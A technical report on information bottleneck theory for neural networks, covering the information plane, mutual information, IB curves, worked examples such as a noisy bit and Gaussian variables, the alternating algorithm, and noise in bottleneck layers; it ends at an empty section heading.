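# The information plane: measuring compression against prediction in information bottleneck training of neural networks

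## What the information plane shows

The information bottleneck (IB) is a method for compressing data while keeping the part that helps to predict something else. It takes an input X, such as a photograph of a face, and a target Y, such as the name of the person in it. An encoder turns X into a representation T, and the method looks for encoders that make T carry much information about Y but little other information about X. In a neural network, T is usually the activity of a hidden layer, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output.

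The information plane is a chart for comparing such encoders. Its horizontal axis is I(X;T), the information T retains about the input, so a lower value means stronger compression. Its vertical axis is I(T;Y), the information T carries about the target, called prediction for short. Each encoder is a point on the chart, and good encoders lie toward the upper left.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the method under this name in *The information bottleneck method* (1999), which they presented at that year's Allerton Conference on Communication, Control, and Computing. Rate–distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, needs a distortion function, which is a rule for how much each error matters. For something like speech, nobody knows the right rule. Tishby and colleagues therefore let a second variable define what matters, such as a transcript if the aim is to recognise words,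 or the speaker's identity if the aim is to recognise voices. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the underlying mathematical problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it as a tool for a different question in information theory.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Both axes measure mutual information, which rests on entropy. The entropy of Y,

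H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the number of yes/no questions that someone needs, on average, to find out the value of Y, as Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explains. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

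Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. Some papers use natural logarithms and report it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert, 2017) illustrates the method with a remote weather station that sends its data over a low-capacity channel to a server, which forecasts the next day's weather. Suppose the station's reading X has only four possible values, all equally likely, and Y is whether it rains the next day. The chance of rain is 90% after reading 1 or 2 and 10% after reading 3 or 4. Then H(X) is 2 bits, and H(Y) is 1 bit because it rains half the time. Knowing the reading reduces the uncertainty about rain to 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

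The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives the same number by another route. It measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

D[p‖q] = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence between p and q is never negative, is zero only when p and q agree, and generally changes when p and q are swapped. For reading 1, the divergence of the forecast (0.9, 0.1) from the long-run frequencies (0.5, 0.5) is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. The other three readings give the same figure by symmetry. Mutual information is the average of this divergence over all inputs, so it is also 0.531 bits here. Training methods for networks use this form because a KL divergence is often easier to compute or bound than an entropy.

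### The chain Y–X–T and the data-processing bound

An encoder has access only to the input. The station cannot measure tomorrow's sky, and a trained image classifier receives the image without its label. Labels shape the network's weights during training, but once the weights are fixed, T depends only on X and perhaps on random noise unrelated to Y. In symbols, p(t|x,y) = p(t|x). Researchers write this Markov condition as the chain Y–X–T, which means that any information T carries about Y must have come through X.

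A limit on prediction follows in two steps. The information that T carries about X and Y together splits up in two ways, depending on which variable comes first:

I(X;T) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

Each term with a bar counts only what T adds once the variable behind the bar is known. Given X, the representation adds nothing about Y, so the Markov condition makes I(T;Y|X) zero. What remains is

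I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). This data-processing bound is the diagonal of the information plane. A point's horizontal distance to the right of the diagonal is I(X;T|Y), the information about the input that T retains beyond what it shares with the target. The same argument with T and Y exchanged gives a second limit, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), because processing the input cannot add information about the target. If a point lies above either line, the estimates used to plot it are wrong.

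### The constrained problem

How much prediction can an encoder achieve with a fixed budget of information about the input? The answer is a function of the budget r:

F(r) = the largest I(T;Y) over all encoders with I(X;T) ≤ r.

*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) states the problem in this form. The 1999 paper instead fixed the prediction and minimised I(X;T), and noted in a footnote that the two versions are equivalent. The graph of F is the IB curve, which depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, not on any particular network.

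Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) collect the curve's general properties in *Bottleneck Problems*. It starts at F(0) = 0, never exceeds r or I(X;Y), and reaches I(X;Y) at the latest when r equals H(X). It is also concave, meaning that each additional bit of r increases F(r) by at most as much as the one before. This follows from mixing encoders. Suppose a biased coin toss decides which of two encoders to use for each input, and T records the outcome. Then I(X;T) and I(Y;T) are weighted averages of the two encoders' values, so the mixture lies on the straight line between their points. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, whose upper edge is concave.

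The weather station example shows the curve flattening. Readings 1 and 2 lead to the same forecast, and so do 3 and 4, so the station can send a single bit that names the pair. This encoder has I(X;T) = 1 bit and I(T;Y) = 0.531 bits, which is all the information the reading carries about Y. Sending the complete reading takes a second bit but doesn't increase I(T;Y). The station can go below one bit by flipping its message at random one time in ten. I(X;T) then drops to 0.531 bits and I(T;Y) to 0.320 bits.

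### The Lagrangian and the slope of the curve

A hard limit on I(X;T) is awkward to impose during optimisation. In practice researchers put a price β on every bit that T retains about X and maximise the IB Lagrangian,

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T).

The points where the Lagrangian equals c lie on the line I(T;Y) = c + βI(X;T), which has slope β and meets the vertical axis at c. Maximising the Lagrangian means sliding this line upwards, without tilting it, to the highest position where it still meets the attainable set. There it touches the IB curve. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (Hsu, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2018) describes the boundary using such supporting lines. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the point of contact is F′(r) = β. An optimal encoder therefore retains information about X up to the point where the last small amount adds β times as much information about Y.

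The table gives the value of the Lagrangian for four encoders of the weather station at three prices.

| What the station sends | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pair, flipped one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.161 | 0.054 | −0.105 |
| The pair | 1 | 0.531 | 0.231 | 0.031 | −0.269 |
| The full reading | 2 | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.469 | −1.069 |

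Of these four, the exact pair scores best when the weight on retained information is 0.3, the noisy pair when it is 0.5 and the constant when it is 0.8. We can check these against the exact curve, because the four readings reduce to two and Wyner and Ziv solved the case of binary X and Y in the 1970s. The noisy pair lies on the curve, at a point where the slope is 0.55. The slope at the origin is 0.64, so at any weight above 0.64 the station can do no better than send a constant.

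Every problem has such a cut-off, and it never exceeds 1. If β is greater than 1, the data-processing bound makes the Lagrangian negative for any encoder that retains something about X, so a constant encoder, whose Lagrangian is zero, is optimal. Useful values of β therefore lie between 0 and 1. Since F(r) ≤ r, the curve's initial slope is at most 1. Tishby and colleagues wrote in the original paper that the curves leave the origin with infinite slope, but later work, including a 2017 paper that Tishby co-wrote, gives the slope as finite.

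Each value of the trade-off weight between compression and prediction selects a single point only where the curve bends. Along a straight stretch, the same weight makes every point equally optimal, so it can't be used to choose among them. This problem arises when the input determines the label.

### Two conventions for β

The 1999 paper put β on the prediction term instead of the compression term. It minimised I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), so a large β means little compression. Dividing that expression by −β turns the minimisation into a maximisation of I(T;Y) − (1/β)I(X;T), so the weight on compression is the reciprocal of the 1999 paper's β.

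| | β as a price on I(X;T) | β as a weight on I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) | minimise I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) |
| Slope of the touching line | β | 1/β |
| Useful range | 0 to 1 | 1 upwards |
| Stronger compression | larger β | smaller β |
| Equivalent values | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 1000, 100, 10, 2, 1 |

Work on training networks mostly uses β to multiply the compression term, I(X;T). *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) does this and warns in a footnote that other papers do the opposite. The nonlinear IB paper by Kolchinsky and colleagues minimises βI(X;T) − I(T;Y), which is the same objective with its sign reversed. Some information theory papers, including *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (Park, Fahs and Assaad, 2026), still use the older convention, in which β multiplies the prediction term,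 I(T;Y). Converting a value of β from one convention to the other means taking its reciprocal. For example, when Gaussian variables X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, the optimal encoder retains nothing until the older β reaches 1/0.8², or about 1.56. In the newer convention the threshold is 0.64, and the encoder retains nothing above it. This report uses the newer convention throughout and converts values from the older one.

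### Three representations of a ten-class problem

The information plane covers a much larger range for image classification than for the weather station. A set of 60,000 distinct images in ten equally frequent classes roughly matches the training set of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. If X is an image drawn at random from this set and Y is its digit, then H(X) = log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits and H(Y) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The image determines the digit, so I(X;Y) is also about 3.3 bits.

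| Representation | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Place on the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | the origin |
| A copy of the label | 3.3 | 3.3 | the corner, where the diagonal meets the ceiling |
| A copy of the input | 15.9 | 3.3 | the far right of the ceiling |

An ideal classifier would compute the copy of the label, which predicts perfectly and retains nothing about the image except the digit. The copy of the input predicts equally well, in the sense that a sufficiently capable decoder could recover the digit from it, but it also carries 12.6 bits that single out one image among the 6,000 in its class. Ordinary training does not penalize those extra bits. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with β = 0 and a noisy hidden layer of two units, it reached nearly perfect prediction on the training data with I(X;T) at about 8 nats (11.5 bits), far to the right of the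 corner. If the input is continuous and T is an exact copy, I(X;T) is infinite and cannot be plotted, which is one reason IB networks add noise.

No encoder can reach a point above the diagonal or above the ceiling at I(X;Y). For the ten digits, the IB curve follows these two lines. Mixing the constant with the label copy gives every point on the diagonal up to the corner, and mixing the label copy with the input copy gives the flat part. When the label is uncertain, the curve is lower and more of the plane is out of reach. For the weather station, the most prediction possible at I(X;T) = 0.531 bits is 0.320 bits, compared with 0.531 bits on the diagonal.

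The attainable region also has a lower boundary, the least I(T;Y) possible for each value of I(X;T). Asoodeh and Calmon identify it with the "privacy funnel", the problem of retaining as much as possible about X while revealing as little as possible about Y. In the digit problem, T lies on this boundary if the images within each class are numbered from 1 to 6,000 and T is the image's number. This T retains 12.6 bits about the image and none about the digit. I(X;T) must therefore exceed 12.6 bits to guarantee that T contains any information about the digit.

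The optimal points are those on the IB curve, though points on its flat part are only weakly optimal. The copy of the input predicts the label as well as any encoder can with that many bits, but the copy of the label predicts it equally well with a fifth of the bits. On the rising part, an encoder can improve one coordinate only by worsening the other.

### Curves, sets of models and training paths

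Published information planes look alike but can show quite different things. The IB curve is a set of optima, calculated without a neural network. Drawing it requires solving the constrained problem for a known distribution, by formula or by algorithm, at many constraint levels or values of the trade-off parameter.

Alemi and colleagues trained a series of networks on MNIST at different values of β and plotted one point for each. They called the result the IB curve, a name still used for such plots. But each point depends on how well the optimiser did, what the chosen encoder could express and how the two coordinates were estimated. With accurate estimates, the points lie on or below the true curve. The points also depend on the data used for measurement. As β fell, prediction rose on the training images but not necessarily on the test images.

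The third kind of plot follows one network through training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each hidden layer as a separate T, so the layers form a chain of points at any moment. Repeating the measurement after successive epochs, or passes through the training data, traces a path for each layer. They trained their networks on the usual classification loss, without β. The term "information plane" now mostly refers to this kind of plot. The 1999 paper used it for the plane where the optimal curves lie, whereas Goldfeld and Polyanskiy define it as the trajectory of the pair (I(X;T), I(T;Y)) across training epochs.

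Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, also treat compression as a fall in I(X;T) during training. In one of their MNIST networks, I(X;T) fell sharply within the first hundred epochs and settled just above log₂ 10 bits, a sign that the representation had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. On the plane, this is a move left towards the point where T is a copy of the label. A move left along the IB curve looks the same, but it reflects a change to a different optimal encoder under a higher penalty on I(X;T).

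## Calculating the theoretical limit for a given problem

To judge a network's point on the information plane, we need to know the highest I(T;Y) that any encoder could reach at the same I(X;T). How accurately we can calculate this limit depends on what we know about the joint distribution of X and Y. We can calculate some bounds with almost no knowledge of this distribution. The whole limit curve has a formula for a few families of problems, and we can usually compute it numerically for small discrete problems.

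### Bounds that need no optimisation

The diagonal can be drawn without data, and the ceiling H(Y) requires only the label frequencies. The tighter ceiling, I(X;Y), also requires H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. H(Y) exceeds I(X;Y) by H(Y|X), so the two ceilings coincide when the input determines the label.

The difference can be large. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be the same bit flipped with probability 0.1, as in the weather station example with paired readings. H(Y) is 1 bit, but the tighter limit, I(X;Y), is only 0.531 bits. If a plot showed only H(Y), a perfect encoder would appear to miss almost half of the information it could have predicted.

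The IB curve also has a simple lower bound. Consider an encoder that passes X on unchanged with some fixed probability and otherwise sends a blank. Varying that probability from 0 to 1 traces the straight line from the origin to (H(X), I(X;Y)), and the IB curve can never fall below it. For the noisy bit, the line gives 0.266 bits of prediction at I(X;T) = 0.5. Asoodeh and Calmon prove that if Y is a copy of X that is erased 30% of the time, every encoder gets exactly 0.7 bits about Y for each bit it retains about X, so the attainable region is a single line segment.

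The curve is concave, so it also lies below its tangent at the origin. Asoodeh and Calmon give the slope of that tangent as the largest possible value of

D[q(y)‖p(y)] / D[q(x)‖p(x)],

where q(x) is any alternative distribution of inputs and q(y) is the label distribution it produces. The ratio measures how far the labels shift when the inputs shift. Finding its maximum does take an optimisation, though a much smaller one than finding the curve. For the noisy bit the slope is 0.64, which puts the limit at half a bit between 0.266 and 0.320.

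### The noisy bit, solved exactly

For this problem we can close the remaining gap. Let the encoder flip X once more, with probability δ, and send the result as T. Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p. Then I(X;T) = 1 − h(δ). T differs from Y when exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability

q = 0.1(1 − δ) + 0.9δ = 0.1 + 0.8δ,

so I(T;Y) = 1 − h(q). With δ = 0.11 the encoder retains 0.500 bits about X. Here q is 0.188, and the prediction is 0.303 bits.

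Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, which Wyner and Ziv published in 1973, proves that these encoders are optimal. For any encoder, once the receiver sees a particular value t, some uncertainty v about X remains, and the uncertainty about Y is then a fixed function g(v) = h(0.1 + 0.8h⁻¹(v)), where h⁻¹ returns the probability below one half. Wyner and Ziv showed that g is convex, so the average of g(v) over t is at least g of the average v. This means that H(Y|T) ≥ g(H(X|T)) for every encoder, which caps I(T;Y) at each value of I(X;T). An encoder reaches the cap if every value of T leaves the same uncertainty about X, as it does with random flipping.

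Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, uses this solution to test numerical methods and pairs it with a formula for the slope from Witsenhausen and Wyner's 1975 paper. With β as the price on I(X;T), the formula becomes

β = 0.8 · log((1 − q)/q) / log((1 − δ)/δ).

| Flip probability δ | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0 |
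| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.368 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.493 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.560 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.604 |
| 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.626 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.640 |

As δ approaches one half, the slope tends to (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Values of β between 0.49 and 0.64 cover the first 71% of the horizontal range, while those below 0.25 cover roughly the last 1%. Evenly spaced values of β would therefore put most of their points very close together.

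The convexity of g also determines the lower edge of the attainable region, for which Hsu and colleagues derived a counterpart they call Mr. Gerber's Lemma. For a fair bit, the lower edge is the straight line traced by the encoder that sends blanks. Blanking therefore gives the lowest I(T;Y) of any encoder at a given I(X;T), but the best encoder does only slightly better. When I(X;T) is 0.5 bits, every encoder has an I(T;Y) between 0.266 and 0.303 bits. The region is less than 0.04 bits tall everywhere, so if the estimates of I(T;Y) are off by that much, a plot of this problem cannot distinguish the best encoder from the worst.

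Larger problems with known curves are easy to build from this one, because Witsenhausen and Wyner proved that the curve for n independent copies of a problem is the original curve scaled by n on both axes. Twelve copies of the noisy bit give an input with 4,096 possible values and a target that is the same twelve bits after noise has flipped some of them at random. The input carries 6.37 bits of information about the target, which is the ceiling on prediction. A representation that keeps 6.00 bits about the input can hold at most 3.63 bits about the target.

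### The self-consistent equations

Most discrete problems have no such formula. For these problems, Tishby and colleagues derived a set of equations that any optimal encoder must satisfy. They treated each probability p(t|x) as a variable and found the conditions under which a small change no longer improves the Lagrangian.

Raising p(t|x) slightly changes the two terms of the objective at these rates:

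- I(X;T) changes at the rate p(x) log₂ [p(t|x)/p(t)].
- I(T;Y) changes at the rate p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|t)/p(y)], summed over y.

For each x, the probabilities p(t|x) must add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. At an optimum, no such exchange can improve the objective, so the second rate minus β times the first must be the same for every t in use, though it may vary with x.

Next, rewrite the sum in the second rate as a difference of two divergences:

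Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|t)/p(y)] = D[p(y|x)‖p(y)] − D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)].

The first divergence doesn't involve t, so it can join the terms that depend on x alone. Solving for p(t|x) gives the first of three equations:

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)]/β) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

The sums run over x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that x add up to one. The second equation gives how often the encoder uses each t, and the third gives the prediction of Y that each t implies.

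In the first equation, the encoder tends to assign an input x to a value t that gives a similar prediction to x itself. The mismatch between the two predictions is measured by the KL divergence, which follows from the calculation and isn't chosen in advance. The encoder is nearly deterministic when β is small, because even a slight mismatch then makes an assignment much less likely, and it becomes more random as β grows.

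Tishby and colleagues call this a formal solution because the forecasts p(y|t) on the right-hand side depend on the encoder on the left. The equations are necessary but not sufficient for optimality. A constant encoder satisfies them at every β, since its forecasts are all equal and the equations then give every input the same distribution over t. For the noisy bit at β = 0.56, the constant encoder scores 0 on the Lagrangian and the optimal one scores 0.023 bits.

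### The alternating algorithm

Solving the equations in turn gives an algorithm that generalises Blahut–Arimoto, the standard method for calculating rate–distortion curves. The algorithm needs the complete table of p(x,y).

1. Choose β, the number of values T may take, and a random starting encoder p(t|x).
2. Calculate p(t) from the encoder.
3. Calculate the forecast p(y|t) for each t.
4. Calculate the divergence D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)] for every pair of x and t, and use the first equation to get a new encoder.
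5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops changing, then record I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as one point.
6. Change β and start again.

For the noisy bit at β = 0.56, suppose the initial encoder has δ = 0.2. One pass lowers δ to 0.183 and a second lowers it to 0.169. Further passes bring it closer to the exact answer of 0.11.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) gives a fully specified example with three inputs, three labels and a two-valued T. From a random start, with a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁹, the algorithm took 108 passes to reach one of the paper's encoders. Converted to bits, the information T retains is 0.360 about X and 0.056 about the label, out of a maximum of 0.128 about the label. The encoder sends the second input to the first value of T 96% of the time, the third input 78% of the time and the first input 20% of the time.

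No pass can make the objective worse, so its value always converges, but the result may not be the global minimum. The objective is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all of them together, and Tishby and colleagues state that their convergence proof does not imply a unique solution. To reduce this risk, researchers usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the best result, or use annealing, in which the solution at one β becomes the starting point for the next. Annealing can begin with a constant encoder and lower β, or begin with a detailed encoder and raise β. According to Agmon, the second approach is now the common one. An exactly constant encoder needs a small perturbation at the start, because the algorithm would otherwise never leave it.

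Each pass takes about |X| × |T| × |Y| multiplications, where |X| is the number of possible values of X, and likewise for T and Y. Asoodeh and Calmon prove that T needs no more values than X has, one fewer than the earlier bound allowed. Inputs with identical forecasts can also be merged before the calculation, as with the paired weather readings.

The number of passes is harder to predict. It rises steeply near critical values of β, where an optimal encoder gains or loses a value of T. For the noisy bit, we can calculate this effect by differentiating the update rule. Close to the solution, halving the remaining error takes about two passes at β = 0.56 and about 22 at β = 0.63, just below the threshold.

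Agmon avoids most of this repetition with a differential equation for how the optimal encoder changes as β changes. From each solved point, the method takes a step in the direction the equation predicts, then corrects the result with a fixed number of ordinary passes. Its error shrinks with the square of the step size, whereas the error of annealing shrinks only in proportion to the step size. On a noisy bit with flip probability 0.3, even a fairly coarse grid gave a curve that looked identical to the exact one. The method loses accuracy at the critical values, where it also has to detect what kind of change is taking place.

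With a binary input, a geometric method from Witsenhausen and Wyner avoids local optima. Asoodeh and Calmon present it using the function H(Y′) − βH(X′), where X′ is a bit that equals 1 with probability p and Y′ is the resulting target. The method finds the function's lower convex envelope, which is the shape of a string stretched tightly underneath its graph against p. The points where the envelope touches the graph around the true p(x) give the best distributions of X given each value of T. For the noisy bit below β = 0.64, the graph has a hump at p = 0.5 and a dip on each side, and the envelope touches the dips at δ and 1 − δ. At 0.64 the hump disappears and the best encoder is a constant. For larger alphabets the graph becomes a surface in many dimensions, and finding its envelope is about as hard as the original problem.

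### Jointly Gaussian variables

A table of probabilities doesn't work for continuous inputs, but *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives a complete solution for one important continuous case, in which the vectors X and Y are jointly Gaussian. Globerson and Tishby had already shown that a Gaussian T is optimal in that case. This reduces the search over all encoders to a search over noisy linear ones, T = AX + noise, where A is a matrix.

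With one-dimensional X and Y and a correlation of ρ, the curve is

F(r) = −½ log₂ (1 − ρ² + ρ² · 2^(−2r)).

The Gaussian curve has a slope of ρ² at the origin. For ρ = 0.8, prediction can't exceed 0.737 bits, and keeping half a bit, one bit or two bits about the input allows at most 0.278, 0.472 or 0.661 bits of prediction. The noisy bit also has a correlation of 0.8 and an initial slope of 0.64, but its limit at half a bit is 0.303 bits, so correlation alone doesn't determine the curve outside the Gaussian family.

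With vectors, the solution first splits X into separate directions. These are the directions of canonical correlation analysis, a method from the 1930s that finds the combination of X most correlated with some combination of Y, then the next most correlated, and so on. Call the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and onwards, from largest to smallest. Chechik and colleagues work with the eigenvalues λᵢ = 1 − ρᵢ² of the matrix Σ_{x|y}Σ_x⁻¹, which compares the covariance of X once Y is known with its covariance beforehand. In this report's convention for β, their result is that the encoder should use direction i only if β < ρᵢ², and should then send it with a signal-to-noise ratio of

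(ρᵢ² − β) / (β(1 − ρᵢ²)).

The coordinates of the optimal point follow, with both sums taken over the directions in use:

I(X;T) = ½ Σ log₂ [(1 − β)ρᵢ² / (β(1 − ρᵢ²))]

I(T;Y) = ½ Σ log₂ [(1 − β) / (1 − ρᵢ²)]

As β falls from 1, nothing happens until it reaches ρ₁². The strongest direction then enters, at first with a signal of zero strength, and grows. The next enters at ρ₂². Chechik and colleagues illustrate this with four directions whose squared correlations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The formulas give these points:

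| β | Directions in use | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.81 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5.73 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 12.65 | 2.47 |
| towards 0 | 4 | unbounded | 2.49 |

The curve stays smooth even though the number of dimensions jumps, because each new dimension starts at zero strength. In the last rows of the table, increasing the information kept about the input from 5.73 to 12.65 bits adds only 0.28 bits of prediction.

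In the same example, an encoder limited to the two strongest directions follows the optimal curve until β reaches 0.3. It then falls below the curve and levels off at 2.16 bits about Y, however many bits it retains about X. A network with too few units in its bottleneck can fall short of the limit for the same reason, even with perfect training.

### Other computable cases

Few other distributions have a known exact curve. Chechik and colleagues could name only binary variables and certain self-similar distributions. More recent work mostly gives bounds or solves a variant of the problem.

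Heavy-tailed data are one example. Park and colleagues study X = Y + noise where both parts follow a symmetric stable distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian but otherwise has infinite variance. They find the best encoder of the form T = kX + noise, with noise from the same family. If a is the tail index (2 for a Gaussian, lower for heavier tails) and ρ is the ratio of the scale of Y to that of X, the best linear encoder gives

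I(T;Y) = (1/a) log₂ [2^(ar) / (ρ^a + (1 − ρ^a)2^(ar))]

at a budget of r bits. They also prove that for any a below 2 some other encoder does strictly better, so this formula is a floor under the IB curve. Together with the ceiling I(X;Y), it can still pin the limit down well. For Cauchy variables, where a = 1, with ρ = 0.5, the ceiling is exactly 1 bit. The formula gives 0.83 bits at a budget of 3 bits and 0.96 at 5, so the unknown limit at 5 bits lies somewhere in the last twentieth of a bit.

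Asoodeh and Calmon derive an upper bound on the curve for the case where X is Y plus independent Gaussian noise and Y has any distribution with a density. They calculate the bound from the entropies of X and Y and the noise variance. It is exact when Y is also Gaussian.

Kamatsuka and Yoshida change the vertical axis to measure how much seeing T reduces a decision-maker's expected loss. If the decision is a probability forecast and the loss is logarithmic, this reduction is I(T;Y), as in the ordinary problem. If the decision is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, it is the reduction in the variance of Y. The alternating algorithm stays the same, except that the expected loss from acting on t when the input is x replaces the KL divergence. It still isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum.

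The best encoder depends on the loss. In the three-by-three example, at the same I(X;T) of 0.360 bits, the squared-error version sends the third input to the first value of T 94% of the time, compared with 78% in the original version. A limit calculated for one loss is therefore the wrong one for judging a system built to minimise another.

For classification into two classes, *Pareto-Optimal Data Compression for Binary Classification Tasks* (Tegmark and Wu, 2019) reduces even an image to a single number, the probability of one class given the image, without losing any information about its class. Tegmark and Wu then sort this number into bins and let T be the bin. Changing the number of bins and their boundaries traces a Pareto frontier, the set of encoders that no other encoder can beat on one coordinate without being worse on the other.

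Their horizontal axis is the entropy H(T), which equals I(X;T) for a deterministic encoder like theirs. Each point on the frontier is therefore attainable on the information plane and lies on or below the IB curve. The frontier can lie far below the curve because it excludes random encoders. For the noisy bit, the class probability takes only two values, so the frontier consists only of the origin and the point (1, 0.531). Tegmark and Wu applied the method to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For images like these, a trained classifier has to supply the class probability, and the frontier is only as accurate as that classifier.

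### Natural images and text

Nobody knows the IB curve for natural images or text, because it depends on a joint distribution that is also unknown. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy wrote in 2020 that solving the IB problem for complicated distributions "seems impossible (even numerically)", and that having only samples adds to the difficulty.

The limit is hard to calculate partly because there are so many possible inputs. A greyscale MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10^1888 different images, so no computer could store the table that the alternating algorithm needs. A more fundamental problem is that the equations require p(y|x), the probability of each label for each particular input. A dataset usually contains an image once, with one label, so it provides almost no direct evidence of how often that image would receive a different one. Running the algorithm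 on the dataset itself is feasible, but it gives the limit for those examples, which can differ greatly from the limit for new ones. Assuming that every image has exactly one correct label gives a known curve made of two straight lines, but people disagree about some images.

For text, even the maximum possible prediction, I(X;Y), is uncertain. If X is a passage and Y is the next word, several words are usually possible, and H(Y|X) depends on their true probabilities, which are unknown. A language model's average log loss on fresh text is at least H(Y|X), up to sampling error, so subtracting that loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(X;Y). A better model can raise this bound, but no model's loss shows how far the bound is from I(X;Y).

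## Building and training a network with a measurable bottleneck

Nobody can calculate the limit for images and text, so researchers train a network and measure how much it compresses and how well it predicts. To do this they need a bottleneck layer T whose I(X;T) is finite and changes smoothly with the weights. An ordinary hidden layer usually has neither property.

### Why the bottleneck needs noise

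Suppose X is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a layer computes T = tanh(X). Divide the range of X into 1,000 equal cells. The value of T determines the cell, so T carries at least log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits about X. With a million cells, this lower bound rises to about 20 bits. The cells can be as fine as we like, so I(X;T) is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses this kind of partition to prove the result for any continuous X and T where T is a function of X, even if only over part of the range.

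Narrowing a layer doesn't make I(X;T) finite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that with tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU units, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy put it, the layer can store the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activity. With ReLU units, I(X;T) is sometimes finite because they output zero for every negative input and can therefore map many inputs to the same value.

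*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of inputs, partly because computers store numbers with finite precision. I(X;T) is then finite, but gradient descent still cannot minimize it. If X is drawn from the 60,000 MNIST training images, a deterministic layer retains all 15.9 bits unless two images produce exactly the same activity. A small change in the weights almost never creates or breaks such a tie, so I(X;T) is piecewise constant and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

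Adding random noise to the layer solves both problems. Let T = f(X) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If f(X) is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s, then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²).

With s/σ = 10 this is 3.3 bits, and with s/σ = 100 it is 6.6 bits. Every tenfold cut in σ adds about 3.3 bits, without limit. The compression coordinate therefore depends on the noise as much as on the weights, and a value of I(X;T) means little without the noise model. The decoder must also receive the noisy T. If researchers add noise only when they measure I(X;T), the network still passes the noiseless T to the decoder.

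Quantisation, which rounds T to a limited number of levels, also keeps I(X;T) finite. But ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the objective is again piecewise constant. Amjad and Geiger suggest a soft version, in which the network outputs a probability for each level and T is drawn at random according to those probabilities. This restores a useful gradient. But with only ten levels, I(X;T) can't exceed log₂ 10 bits, and they doubt that the compression term would have much further effect.

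Noise also affects which representations the IB objective favours. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible relabelling of T. Amjad and Geiger compare a network whose output separates two classes at a single threshold with another that interleaves them along the line. The two score equally on the IB objective, though the first is much easier to use. Adding a little noise makes their scores differ, because it blurs neighbouring values together and so destroys class information in the interleaved version. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the good results of IB training come from such changes to the network and the objective, not from the IB principle. Their argument is a reason not to treat high accuracy as evidence that compression helps, but it is not an objection to measuring the two coordinates of a noisy network.

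### A lower bound on prediction

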